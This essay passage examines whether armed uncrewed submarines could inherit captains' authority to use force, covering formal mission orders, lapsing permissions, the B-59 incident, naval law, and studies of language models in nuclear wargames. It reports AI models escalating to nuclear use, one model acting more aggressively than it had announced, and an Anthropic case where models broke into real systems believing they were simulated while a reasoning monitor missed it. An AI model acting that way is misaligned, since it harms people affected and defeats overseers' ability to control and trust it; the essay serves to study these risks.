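The Senate committee's draft is more precise. It would ban using artificial intelligence for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, so it would also cover a vehicle whose software decided whether to explode after reaching its target. According to Liang, the draft would still let artificial intelligence help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

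### What navies have authorised

American policy would let the US Navy field an uncrewed submarine that chooses a ship and torpedoes it while out of contact, if senior officials had reviewed and approved the weapon. No navy has announced giving a vehicle this authority. Senior American officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed any lethal autonomous weapon, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the review. Congress should know more than the public, because the law requires that it receive yearly reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, and notice of any waiver.

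Underwater drones have already been used in combat. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service announced that one had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, though Russia denied any damage. The submarine was moored, so people could have selected it as the target before they launched the drone. The attack is therefore not evidence that a drone chose its own target.

Evidence from other kinds of drone is mixed. A CSIS paper says that nobody has fielded a weapon that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, but it later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Most drones there become useless when jamming cuts the link to their operators. An uncrewed submarine has to navigate without a link from the start, so its designers have already solved part of the problem, but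 telling a warship from a liner is much harder than steering to a patrol area.

The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that no navy has gone further. Britain kept its letters of last resort secret for decades, and a navy would have good reason not to tell an enemy what its vehicles do when they lose contact. If a vehicle already has authority to choose a target, outsiders have no record of how it has used that authority.

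## Can written orders do for a machine what they do for a captain?

Supporters of armed uncrewed submarines have no public record of machines choosing targets at sea, but they can point to the captains. The argument from precedent runs like this:

1. Navies gave captains who were out of contact authority to use force.
2. They gave it because the captains were out of contact.
3. Uncrewed submarines are out of contact too.
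4. So navies may give uncrewed submarines the same authority.

Captains plainly had such authority, within limits, and seawater isolates a machine as well as it isolates a crew. The argument for giving a machine the same authority therefore depends on whether captains had it because they were isolated. Isolation alone was not enough, since the cook was as far out of contact as the captain and did not have that authority. The navy also had to trust the person it gave the authority to.

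A supporter can repair the argument by saying that navies gave captains authority because captains were both out of contact and reliable in applying orders written before they sailed. The supporter then has to show that a machine would be as reliable in applying such orders. That is much harder than showing that the machine is out of contact, but it doesn't require the machine to resemble a captain in every respect.

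### The supporters' case

In *Automated warfare* (2014), the philosopher George Lucas imagined a crewed vessel near disputed islands in Asia, acting as a command centre for several uncrewed underwater vehicles. Each vehicle searches, reports what it finds, and then carries on or returns. Lucas thought each vehicle would have "about the same degree of autonomy as a human commander" of a crewed surveillance vessel, because both would follow much the same script.

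This claim is narrow. The mission is surveillance, and the two are equal largely because the script leaves the human commander little to decide.

Tim McGeehan, the naval officer who traced how telegraph and radio eroded captains' independence, wants to extend mission command to machines. A commander would give the vehicle a short statement of intent, objectives and limits, then rely on its "initiative" (the quotation marks are McGeehan's). In the second part of his article, published by CIMSEC, an association that studies maritime security, he describes ships over the horizon as a "longstanding Navy precedent for autonomy of subordinate units". He adds that undersea physics may make mission command necessary anyway.

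McGeehan expects commanders to take time to trust machines. He wants them to practise giving orders to the actual software in simulators, push it until it fails, and learn how much supervision it needs. The software would also learn the commander's preferences, so an enemy who captured the vehicle might extract a model of how the commander thinks.

The most developed proposal comes from Don Brutzman and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Their project page, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2017), says that commanders could task and trust uncrewed vehicles "just as they might with other trusted human partners". It also states that releasing uncontrolled armed robots at sea would break the law of armed conflict. Brutzman's group argues that an officer can keep control without a constant communications link if the orders are good enough. It also considers telling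 friend from enemy much simpler at sea than on land. That may be so, but the captains who sank the *Athenia* and the *Awa Maru* both misidentified their targets.

### Orders that software can check

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a technical report funded by the arms maker Raytheon, describes the method and how the group arrived at it. The researchers first tried to imitate a captain. In the mid-1990s they tested *Phoenix*, a six-foot vehicle with a separate computer to do the submarine commander's job by logical reasoning. It worked well at sea, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove that this kind of reasoning would carry out a given mission correctly.

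For the next vehicle, *Aries*, they used a fixed set of steps with fixed moves between them, so they could check every possible outcome and confirm that each mission did what they intended. They found this adequate for any task they expected to give a vehicle. Their method is reliable in a different way from a captain, because they stopped trying to reproduce a captain's reasoning.

Officers write the orders in a structured language with a small vocabulary. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) lists twelve verbs: attack, decontaminate, demolish, illuminate, jam, mark a target, monitor transmissions, patrol, rendezvous, reposition, sample the environment and search. Their definitions are close to ordinary naval usage. "Search", for instance, means "to look for lost or unlocated objects or persons". The list has no verb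 for following a ship, although the group expected to add more verbs.

Each order, or goal, has a place attached to it and names the goal that comes next if it succeeds or fails. One of Brutzman's sample missions has five:

| Goal | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search area A | Take samples in area A | Search area B |
| Take samples in area A | Search area B | Go to the recovery point |
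| Search area B | Rendezvous in area C | Rendezvous in area C |
| Rendezvous in area C | Go to the recovery point | Go to the recovery point |
| Go to the recovery point | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

This mission has 18 possible sequences of successes and failures. The researchers later added a third outcome, the exception, partly for cases in which the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to. In a mission diagram in *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), the vehicle responds to an unexpected problem with "Halt and await further orders". If any of the five goals above could also end in an exception that halts the mission, there would be 35 sequences, which a patient officer could still read through in an afternoon. Missions that repeat a step, such as searching again, need a time limit or a maximum number of attempts to keep the list of sequences finite.

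An officer can write rules of engagement into the orders by marking areas the vehicle must keep out of, setting the hours when a permission applies, or granting an authority in advance. Software first checks the format, such as whether every required entry is present and every number is within bounds. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues explain in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* that correct format is not enough, so they added a check on meaning. One program turns the orders into short statements that connect the mission with its goals, constraints and vehicle, and a second program looks for contradictions. The second program should catch, for example, an order to search an area that another order forbids the vehicle to enter.

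Even the simpler check could have helped in 1945. The last warning that Commander Loughlin saw about the *Awa Maru* left out her route. If the form for such messages had required a route, software would have rejected the warning before anyone broadcast it. Crewed submarines could also benefit from structured orders in this way.

The check on meaning cannot cover two of the group's rules, a limit that matters a great deal for an armed vehicle. Under these rules, a vehicle must not receive a mission unless it can recognise every constraint and accomplish every goal. Brutzman's table marks both "Cannot be expressed in DL", meaning description logic, the formal language that the check uses. Engineers can compare a list of the vehicle's abilities with the list of constraints by other means, but they would have to find out at sea whether its sonar can distinguish a hospital ship from a troopship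 on a noisy night.

### Four missions in simulation

Brutzman and colleagues designed four test missions of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, a vehicle finds a sailor who has fallen overboard and stays with him, close enough to the ship for an operator to take over. In another, a vehicle tracks a lifeboat beyond the horizon, where contact may fail, so its operator has to decide in advance what it should do if that happens. In a third, an armed vehicle is sent to protect a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. It warns the pirates and may attack them if a human commander orders it to.

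In the hardest mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to be sending out a warship's electronic signals. A swarm that attacks as soon as it detects the signals hits the hospital ship. If the vehicles must first identify the ship and get human permission to attack, they hold their fire, report the threat and start looking for the real enemy.

The swarm's mistake resembles Lemp's with the *Athenia*, and the more cautious vehicles clearly do better. But the comparison illustrates the danger without measuring it, because the researchers gave the swarm almost no means of checking what it had found. Much of the protection also comes from the person who must approve lethal force in both missions that involve weapons, so neither mission shows how well a vehicle out of contact would decide whether to fire.

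The researchers do allow for approval given in advance and stored in the vehicle's memory. If an officer had approved attacks on any ship sending out those signals, only the vehicle's own identification step could have kept it from sinking the hospital ship, and an enemy would work hard to defeat that step.

In simulation, a virtual vehicle moving under realistic physics carried out structured orders. The group also ran the sailor mission interactively in two programming languages. It had not yet automated a run through every choice in every mission, or demonstrated the full method, including the check on meaning, for all four missions. It recommended trials at sea but had not yet run them. The group nevertheless concludes in its abstract that people can keep control at long range in "denied, degraded, and deceptive environments", which is more than these tests established.

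Brutzman and colleagues recommend that the navy qualify vehicles in stages, as it qualifies people, through something like Perisher for machines. This would bring machines closer to the captains' precedent. The four levels would start with rescue work beside a ship and end with lethal force against an enemy who uses deception. Even at the highest level, a person would have to confirm what the target was and authorise the attack.

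### A submarine enters forbidden waters

Lucas tested his comparison on a case in which a vehicle finds a rival's submarine surveying the seabed for minerals. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary run by a third country, such as the Philippines, and the vehicle is not allowed to follow. A human captain's standing orders would require him to ask headquarters for clearance or give up the chase. Lucas thought programmers could fairly easily give the vehicle the same rule.

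Suppose that the vehicle is armed and has lost contact, and that its orders are:

- Follow the submarine and record its movements.
- Do not enter the sanctuary without clearance from headquarters.
- If clearance does not arrive within an hour, wait five miles outside the boundary and report when contact returns.
- Fire on the submarine only if it attacks a friendly ship.

These orders settle Lucas's case. The vehicle has a chart of the boundary and an estimate of its position, so it can detect when it is about to cross. It comes up, requests clearance, and withdraws after an hour without a reply. A captain with the same orders should do the same. The vehicle may be more dependable here, since it isn't tempted to cross the line after a submarine it has followed for days.

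Suppose instead that the submarine fires a torpedo from just inside the sanctuary at an allied supply ship outside. The vehicle may fire on a submarine that attacks a friendly ship, and it may not enter the sanctuary, but no order covers whether its torpedo may enter. The software would probably have passed these orders, because a rule about where the vehicle may go does not contradict a rule about when it may shoot.

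A captain can consider what the ban was for. If the government only wanted to avoid annoying the country that runs the sanctuary, he may decide that the supply ship matters more. If he remembers from a briefing that this country is close to joining the war on the other side, he may hold his fire. His officers may remember something he has forgotten. He can also do things that nobody listed, such as warning the supply ship by radio or sending loud sonar pulses to show the submarine's crew that someone is behind them. He may choose badly, and two good captains might well choose differently.

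With a program like Brutzman's, the vehicle's next action depends on how somebody defined the boundary. It fires if the ban covers only the vehicle itself, and does nothing if the ban covers weapons too. The program detects nothing unusual in either case. If a programmer foresaw some such conflict but didn't resolve it, the program reports an exception, and the vehicle halts and waits for orders that can't reach it.

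When written orders don't cover a situation, a captain can notice this, but a program may carry on and do something its commanders never intended. They will learn of it only when contact returns.

A navy could instead install an AI model that reads the orders and works out their purpose, as today's models can often do. Brutzman and colleagues rejected AI for this level of control in 2020, mainly because they thought its behaviour would be too unpredictable for a human operator to take responsibility for. AI has improved enormously since then, and the vehicle might handle the supply ship sensibly. But nobody could list everything it might decide and check the list before it sailed, which is the problem the researchers met with *Phoenix*.

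### Filling gaps or removing them

Orders to captains are short because captains work out what the orders omit. McGeehan notes that Nelson manoeuvred the whole British fleet at Trafalgar with three general tactical signals. Three could be enough because his captains already knew a great deal about fighting at sea and what he wanted.

McGeehan concedes that today's operations are too complex and ambiguous for anyone to write complete instructions in advance, and concludes that commanders must give their subordinates, including machines, wide latitude. But he also acknowledges that a machine may not show human judgement in a new and ambiguous situation. His example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs that followed preset rules briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices. These views are hard to reconcile, because a machine would need latitude in the same situations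 where he doubts its judgement.

Orders written for people can be unclear too. Captain Bill Shafley complained in an article for CIMSEC that commander's intent in the US Navy is "infrequently understandable, let alone actionable". If he is right, captains regularly make sense of poor orders, and a programmer who had to turn the same orders into code would soon find the gaps. Brutzman sees this as a benefit, arguing that if an officer can't fully understand a mission written for a machine, the mission probably needs more work anyway.

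In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist at an Australian defence research centre, proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would decide beforehand what a machine may do during a period when nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, a document in which patients set out which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Advance care directives appeared in the 1970s, when patients wanted to refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life.

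The directive would describe the vehicle and its weaknesses, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may perform and the legal limits on them. It would also set out the commander's aims and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, how to recover a damaged vehicle, and what records the vehicle must keep. Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. For a slow undersea patrol, they could speed up the simulation so that the commander would not have to wait weeks between decisions. Devitt argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should require such a directive, but does not argue that navies should use these weapons. Australia has not adopted the idea.

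Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Much medical evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover enough of what might happen. She warns armed forces to take this seriously. The comparison may be weaker still, because an advance control directive has to work without a human reader, while a patient's directive goes to doctors and relatives who can ask what the patient would have wanted. The British letters of last resort, which also take effect only when some condition is met, have a human reader too.

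She answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited. Planners may be able to find a set of functions small enough to prepare for properly, and the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This is the best reply to the objection about gaps. A navy can restrict the vehicle to places where few surprises are likely, so it does not have to write orders for everything a captain might meet.

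To illustrate how much this could help, suppose that one encounter in a hundred raises a question the orders don't answer, and that encounters are independent. A vehicle that meets ten vessels in a remote patrol area has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such case. In a busy strait, where it might meet 200, the chance is about 87 per cent. An enemy will also try to create awkward cases, as in the hospital-ship mission, so treating them as random probably understates the risk.

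Narrowing the permission to fire leaves other gaps. Devitt imagines an uncrewed vessel that comes near a stranded ship with civilians aboard and can help only by giving away its position. She argues that the vessel's commander should decide beforehand what it ought to do, because commanders are responsible for what their machines fail to do as well as for what they do. The directive gets longer with each such case it has to cover.

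The more a navy narrows the mission, the less the vehicle's authority resembles a captain's, which weakens the argument from precedent. A vehicle sent after one chosen frigate is only semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and a homing torpedo is a closer precedent for it than a submarine captain. A narrow mission may be reasonable, but its supporters have to defend it on its own merits.

### Permissions that lapse

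Orders can also take into account that the vehicle's information becomes less reliable over time. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, suggests in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence supporting it degrades, and regain it only slowly. He was writing mainly about loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that circle over an area before they attack.

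He worries about the moment of recovery. Suppose jamming or decoys have confused such a weapon, and its software has correctly withdrawn permission to attack. If one clear reading is enough to restore permission, an enemy who jams in short pulses can help to choose when the weapon may fire. The weapon could also flip back and forth between "may attack" and "may not". A thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, instead of using 19 for both.

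Oktenli wants designers to list the evidence that each kind of action requires. A machine that lost any essential item would immediately lose permission to take that action. Restoring permission would require evidence that persists, confirmation from an independent source, a new instruction from an operator, or some combination of these. The new permission would apply only to the evidence that restored it, so a weapon that lost one target and found another could not carry the permission over. Testers would then try to make the recovery rule restore permission too early.

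One objection is that an enemy could protect its forces by jamming all the time. Oktenli replies that jamming spoils the weapon's information whatever the weapon is permitted to do, and that leaving its permissions unchanged merely "converts uncertainty into permission". He would still let the weapon navigate, track and pass on data, but not attack. His reply is a good reason not to shoot on bad evidence, though the enemy still benefits whenever a weapon holds its fire.

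Applying the idea under water raises a difficulty that loitering munitions mostly don't have, because it is normal for a submarine to hear nothing from shore. If being out of contact counts as degraded evidence, the vehicle loses permission to fire every time it dives deep, but if it doesn't count, the vehicle can keep using its permission after a ceasefire it hasn't heard about. A navy might compromise by letting each broadcast the vehicle receives renew the permission for three days, so that it could fire while out of contact but not on weeks-old information.

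Under such a rule, *Queenfish* would have lost permission to sink merchant ships when she missed the first broadcasts about the *Awa Maru*. She would have regained that permission at Saipan, where the crew picked up the full message, so the rule alone would not have prevented the sinking. Software would presumably have applied the message that the crew filed away.

The rule takes authority away after a long silence, which is the opposite of what a letter of last resort does. In the sanctuary example, a vehicle that had heard nothing for more than three days could no longer fire at all. Nobody would need to decide whether its torpedo might cross the boundary, but the supply ship would get no help from it.

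## Would a machine have judged better than the officers of B-59?

The officers of B-59 had to judge whether the explosions, lights and noise around them meant war, and no written order could have settled that question. People can draw opposite lessons about machines from how the officers made that judgment.

One lesson is that a person prevented a disaster by doubting that war had begun. If Ketov and Leonenko are right, Arkhipov stopped Savitsky's dive because he noticed a signal light that he had not been ordered to look for. The crew of B-130 worked out for themselves that the charges were too weak to be an attack. A program that only compared events with a list might have missed both the signal light and the weakness of the charges.

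People also created the danger. Savitsky was exhausted and may well have thought he was about to die. A computer doesn't get tired or afraid. An uncrewed submarine has no one aboard to protect, so its owners could order it to let the enemy shoot first, which is a hard order to give a crew.

Besides heat and fear, the officers faced ambiguous American signals, which would have reached a machine's sensors too. The machine's interpretation would have depended on how its designers had set it up.

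### Three machines in Savitsky's place

Suppose B-59 had been uncrewed and a computer had authority to fire any torpedo aboard. The boat would still have had to come up to recharge its batteries, so the destroyers would probably have found it.

A *return-fire machine* shoots as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. A *never-first machine* may shoot only after an enemy weapon has damaged it. An *evidence-weighing machine* estimates how likely it is that war has begun, as a current AI model could, and shoots if the estimate is high enough.

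| Event | Return-fire machine | Never-first machine | Evidence-weighing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling charges | Fires if any nearby explosion counts as an attack | Holds fire, because the hull is intact | Depends on whether it knows about such signals |
| Searchlights | Holds fire | Holds fire | Unsure, because a light can help to identify a boat or to aim at it |
| Apparent gunfire alongside | Fires if its sensors classify the flashes and bangs as gunfire | Holds fire, because nothing has hit it | Should notice that hundreds of shots have all missed |

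The return-fire machine would have fired when the first charges exploded, more than three hours before B-59 surfaced, if its designers had counted any explosion near the hull as an attack. With a rule that required a hole in the hull, it would have held fire all evening.

The same machine might also have fired from B-36. According to the National Security Archive, the brigade's captains wrote in their draft report that a torpedo had been fired at B-36 and missed because she was diving so fast. The American ships had orders not to attack, so the crew had probably misinterpreted something. B-36's captain did not fire back.

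A related rule would let an armed vehicle attack only ships that are firing. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, discuss this rule as a way to keep a machine from sinking neutral warships, but point out that it would make the machine much less useful for strikes or for closing off an area of sea. The rule would also have been a poor safeguard on 27 October, when practice charges and photographic flashes both resembled weapons fire.

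A machine with a rule never to fire first would have been safer than Savitsky, because nothing that happened that evening would have made it fire. But that safety would have come from the rule, not from better judgement. Savitsky's written orders for the nuclear torpedo were even stricter, since they required permission from the minister of defence. The machine's advantage is that it can't lose its temper and break its rule. A lock on the torpedo that needed a code from Moscow would have given similar protection against a nuclear launch without removing the crew.

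The never-first rule has a drawback in a real war, because the first torpedo to hit an uncrewed submarine would probably sink it before it could shoot back. A navy might accept that for a cheap vehicle, but would be unlikely to accept it for one bought to sink an enemy fleet. An enemy might also use more force against a vehicle with no crew. The Americans used practice charges at least partly because killing a Soviet crew could have started a war, and they might have been more willing to use real depth charges if they had known nobody was aboard.

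The evidence-weighing machine is harder to predict. Suppose that American radio bulletins have led it to put the chance of war at one in ten, and it then detects fifteen explosions near the hull. If it expects such explosions 90 per cent of the time in war and 1 per cent of the time in peace, its new estimate is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91, or 91 per cent

Now suppose that it knows about signalling charges and takes into account that none of the explosions has done any damage. It might expect fifteen harmless explosions 1 per cent of the time in war, but half the time when destroyers find a submarine during a crisis. The estimate becomes:

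(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

These numbers are invented, but they show that a machine unaffected by stress could reach either conclusion. Its designers would also have to decide how likely it must judge war to be before it fires. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a machine with no information about signalling charges would have attacked.

Once B-59 had surfaced, there was more evidence of what the Americans intended. Arkhipov said that destroyers cut across the boat's path, aimed their guns at it and shouted through loudspeakers to stop engines. The aimed guns suggested an attack, but people who mean to sink a submarine have little reason to shout instructions at it. A machine could have used the shouting as evidence only if its designers had given it a microphone above the water.

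Nobody can settle the question by describing the events of 27 October to a current AI model and asking what it would do. Accounts of B-59 are so common that the model's training data almost certainly includes the outcome.

### AI models in simulated crises

Invented crises avoid this problem, and researchers have used them to test many language models, which are AI systems that work mainly with text. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and co-authors, 2024) reports an early experiment in which all five models tested escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

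In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

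In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy the other country. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with. If the effect is real, it matters for submarines, because a hunted submarine with a nearly flat battery also faces a deadline.

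The experiment's rule about accidents was its closest parallel to B-59. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The opponent saw the action but didn't know it was unintended, much as the Soviet crews heard explosions without knowing what the Americans meant by them. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2.

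Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If he is right, an uncrewed submarine's lack of fear is partly a disadvantage. Another explanation he offers is that people may be less firmly opposed to using nuclear weapons than the record since 1945 suggests, because every crisis we can study ended without their use.

Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the results led to alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the models' own choices stopped short of nuclear attacks on cities in more than 95 per cent of games, even though aggression was correlated with winning in Payne's game and the accident rule forced further escalation. This is a fair criticism of the headlines,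 but it is less reassuring about a submarine, since people feared that B-59 would fire one tactical nuclear weapon at a destroyer.

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay similarly argues that abstract scenarios like Payne's reveal little about real escalation. In his own simulations, he supplies a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the exercise hundreds of times. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and the most common endings are stalemates, pauses and bargaining. He gives no rates, so nobody can compare his results directly with Payne's.

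A much larger test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, repeated every question five times and collected 380,560 answers. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In those, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Each question stood alone, so the models never faced an opponent's response or a crisis that built up over many turns. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, so the test can't show whether officers would have done better.

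Small changes to the set-up can greatly alter the results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

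Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, show how much a user can reduce a model's tendency to escalate. They ran a small model ten times with each of several settings. Making its answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to think about ways to de-escalate, without changing the randomness, cut the score by 57 per cent. They tested only one model, but the result fits the comparison of the three machines, where the designers' choices largely determined what happened. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also ran a wargame with AI players, and they think nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

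Models have also misjudged their surroundings outside wargames. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on security tests in which its models broke into real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. It found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that the systems were real. Savitsky reportedly made the opposite mistake, taking a peacetime encounter for war, but he too may have fitted new evidence to what he already believed.

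### How much are these models like naval software?

So far, these models have little in common with the software that fires naval weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He expects such models to advise human strategists, as some already do.

Weapons at sea have long used much simpler systems. The American CAPTOR mine, in service since 1979, is a torpedo launcher moored in deep water that releases a torpedo when it detects the sound of an approaching enemy submarine. Sparrow and Lucas consider it arguably autonomous already. It has no representation of a crisis or of an opponent's intentions. It might misidentify a sound, but a close deadline or being addressed in English would not cause it to escalate.

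The models in these experiments also received a written account of events that somebody had already interpreted. Interpreting them was the hardest part aboard B-59. A model that answers sensibly when told that a destroyer is dropping signalling charges might still fail to recognise them from a sonar recording.

The experiments would be more relevant if a navy used a language model to interpret a vehicle's orders or judge a contact's intentions. The navy would still need to test the model it planned to install, because newer models have replaced those in the studies and behaviour differs greatly between models.

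### Twenty captains and twenty copies

A navy that replaced its captains with software would probably put the same program in many vehicles. Suppose that 20 captains each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a signal as an attack, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent

If 20 captains each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a signal, the chance that all 20 misread it is 0.01²⁰, which is effectively zero. Twenty identical programs given the same signal would either all read it correctly or all misread it, so if the program has a 1 per cent chance of error, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 20 get it wrong.

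Both cases average 0.2 mistakes per signal, so the choice depends on how much harm one mistake does. If a single nuclear torpedo would start a nuclear war, the programs are safer, because the chance of disaster is 1 per cent instead of 18. If the enemy would accept one sinking as an accident but treat 20 simultaneous attacks as the start of a war, the captains are much safer.

Captains are not fully independent of one another. They take the same courses and hear the same broadcasts, so one misleading message could fool many of them. Uncrewed vehicles in different waters would seldom receive exactly the same signal, and copies of an AI model can give different answers even to the same question. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear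 one in others.

Reducing the randomness would make each vehicle more predictable, but it would also make the vehicles more likely to err together. Keeping the randomness would not provide a check like Arkhipov's, because he had a reason to disagree with Savitsky, while two runs of a model may disagree by chance.

A designer could have a second program check the first. Anthropic found some support for this when it showed fresh copies of one model individual pieces of evidence from an incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. But a monitoring program that read the original model's reasoning accepted its claim that everything was simulated, and would have missed the incident. A checker for an armed vehicle should therefore probably see the sensor data without the first program's explanation. The two programs could still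 share blind spots.

### Tricks that work twice

An enemy could exploit such a blind spot. If it captured one vehicle, it could play thousands of sounds to the software until one made the software classify a hospital ship as a destroyer. The same sound should then work against every vehicle that runs the same version.

Captains can be tricked too, but an enemy can't practice on a copy of a captain. If a trick had an even chance of fooling each captain independently, it would fool ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. The first captain to see through it could also warn the others at the next opportunity.

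The language of a question has no bearing on whether a nuclear strike is justified, but in Touchent's results it completely changed one model's answer. Some equally irrelevant feature of a sonar recording might change how a program classifies a ship, and an enemy might look for such a feature.

Models can also miss deception that a careful opponent might notice. In Payne's games, each side announced what it would do before acting. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when little was at stake, but at higher levels of escalation it did more than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves. The other models did not adjust, although their records of earlier turns contained the pattern.

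The best reply is that the vehicles' owners can search for these weaknesses first. They can run the software thousands of times before it goes to sea and, when they find a mistake, correct it in every copy. No navy could put a captain through 10,000 versions of the B-59 encounter. If software completed that many independent trials without a wrongful attack, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.03 per cent per encounter, by the same method as for the missile patrols. The bound applies only to encounters like those in the trials, and an enemy would try to create different ones.

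Anthropic's work after the security incidents shows how much testing and correction can currently achieve. In a replica of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is an improvement, but the company had not found the problem in earlier tests because none had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the replica was a simulation, so the result may not predict how they would behave in a real system. A navy would have the same difficulty predicting how its software would behave on patrol if the software could tell a patrol from an exercise.

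Corrections also have to reach the vehicles. At the 50 bits per second of the 1995 VLF broadcast, a one-megabyte correction would take about 44 hours to send. A short order to hold fire would take seconds, and each vehicle could collect the full correction when it next raised an antenna or returned to base. A faulty correction would spread as widely as a good one. A navy could guard against this by testing each correction on a few vehicles first, but the others would then keep the original fault for longer.

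## In law, is an armed uncrewed submarine a ship or a weapon, and who answers for it?

A navy can correct faulty software but can't put it on trial. The law of naval war reserves most fighting at sea to warships, and it defines a warship partly by the officer who commands it. An armed uncrewed submarine might count as a warship, or it might be only a weapon that somebody else has used.

### What depends on the answer

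Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a country's armed forces and carry that country's markings. A commissioned officer named on the service list must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention but treats most of it as binding custom.

This definition grew out of the abolition of privateering, the government practice of licensing private ships to attack enemy trade. The Paris Declaration banned it in 1856. In 1907 a Hague convention on turning merchant ships into warships set out the tests of command and discipline that the 1982 convention later adopted. The armed merchant cruiser that Lemp thought he had found in 1939 would have been a converted merchant ship.

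Only warships may exercise "belligerent rights" at sea, according to *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point. These are the rights to attack enemy ships, stop and search merchant vessels, and enforce a blockade.

A vessel's status matters in peacetime too. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) explains that a ship may pass through another country's coastal waters if its passage is innocent, though a submarine must do so on the surface with its flag showing. A mine or torpedo has no such right, and its presence there without consent violates the country's sovereignty. Status can also affect how a crisis develops, because an attack on a warship may entitle its owner to use force in self-defence, while an attack on a weapon might not.

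Whether an uncrewed craft is a ship or a weapon may matter less when it is used to sink enemy warships. In 2024 Ukraine sank three Russian naval vessels with uncrewed surface craft that it calls drones or weapons and does not seem to have registered as warships. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones in the Red Cross's academic journal, argues that a country at war may use such a craft as it would use a torpedo, without the craft having any rights of its own. Nasu and Letts are stricter. Except in self-defence, they think, a vehicle without warship status may attack only if a warship launched it and keeps enough control over it. An Orca that left from a pier and stayed deep for two days would fail that test. But the test may be too strict, because armies have long fired on enemy ships from coastal batteries, which are not warships either.

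### A warship with nobody aboard

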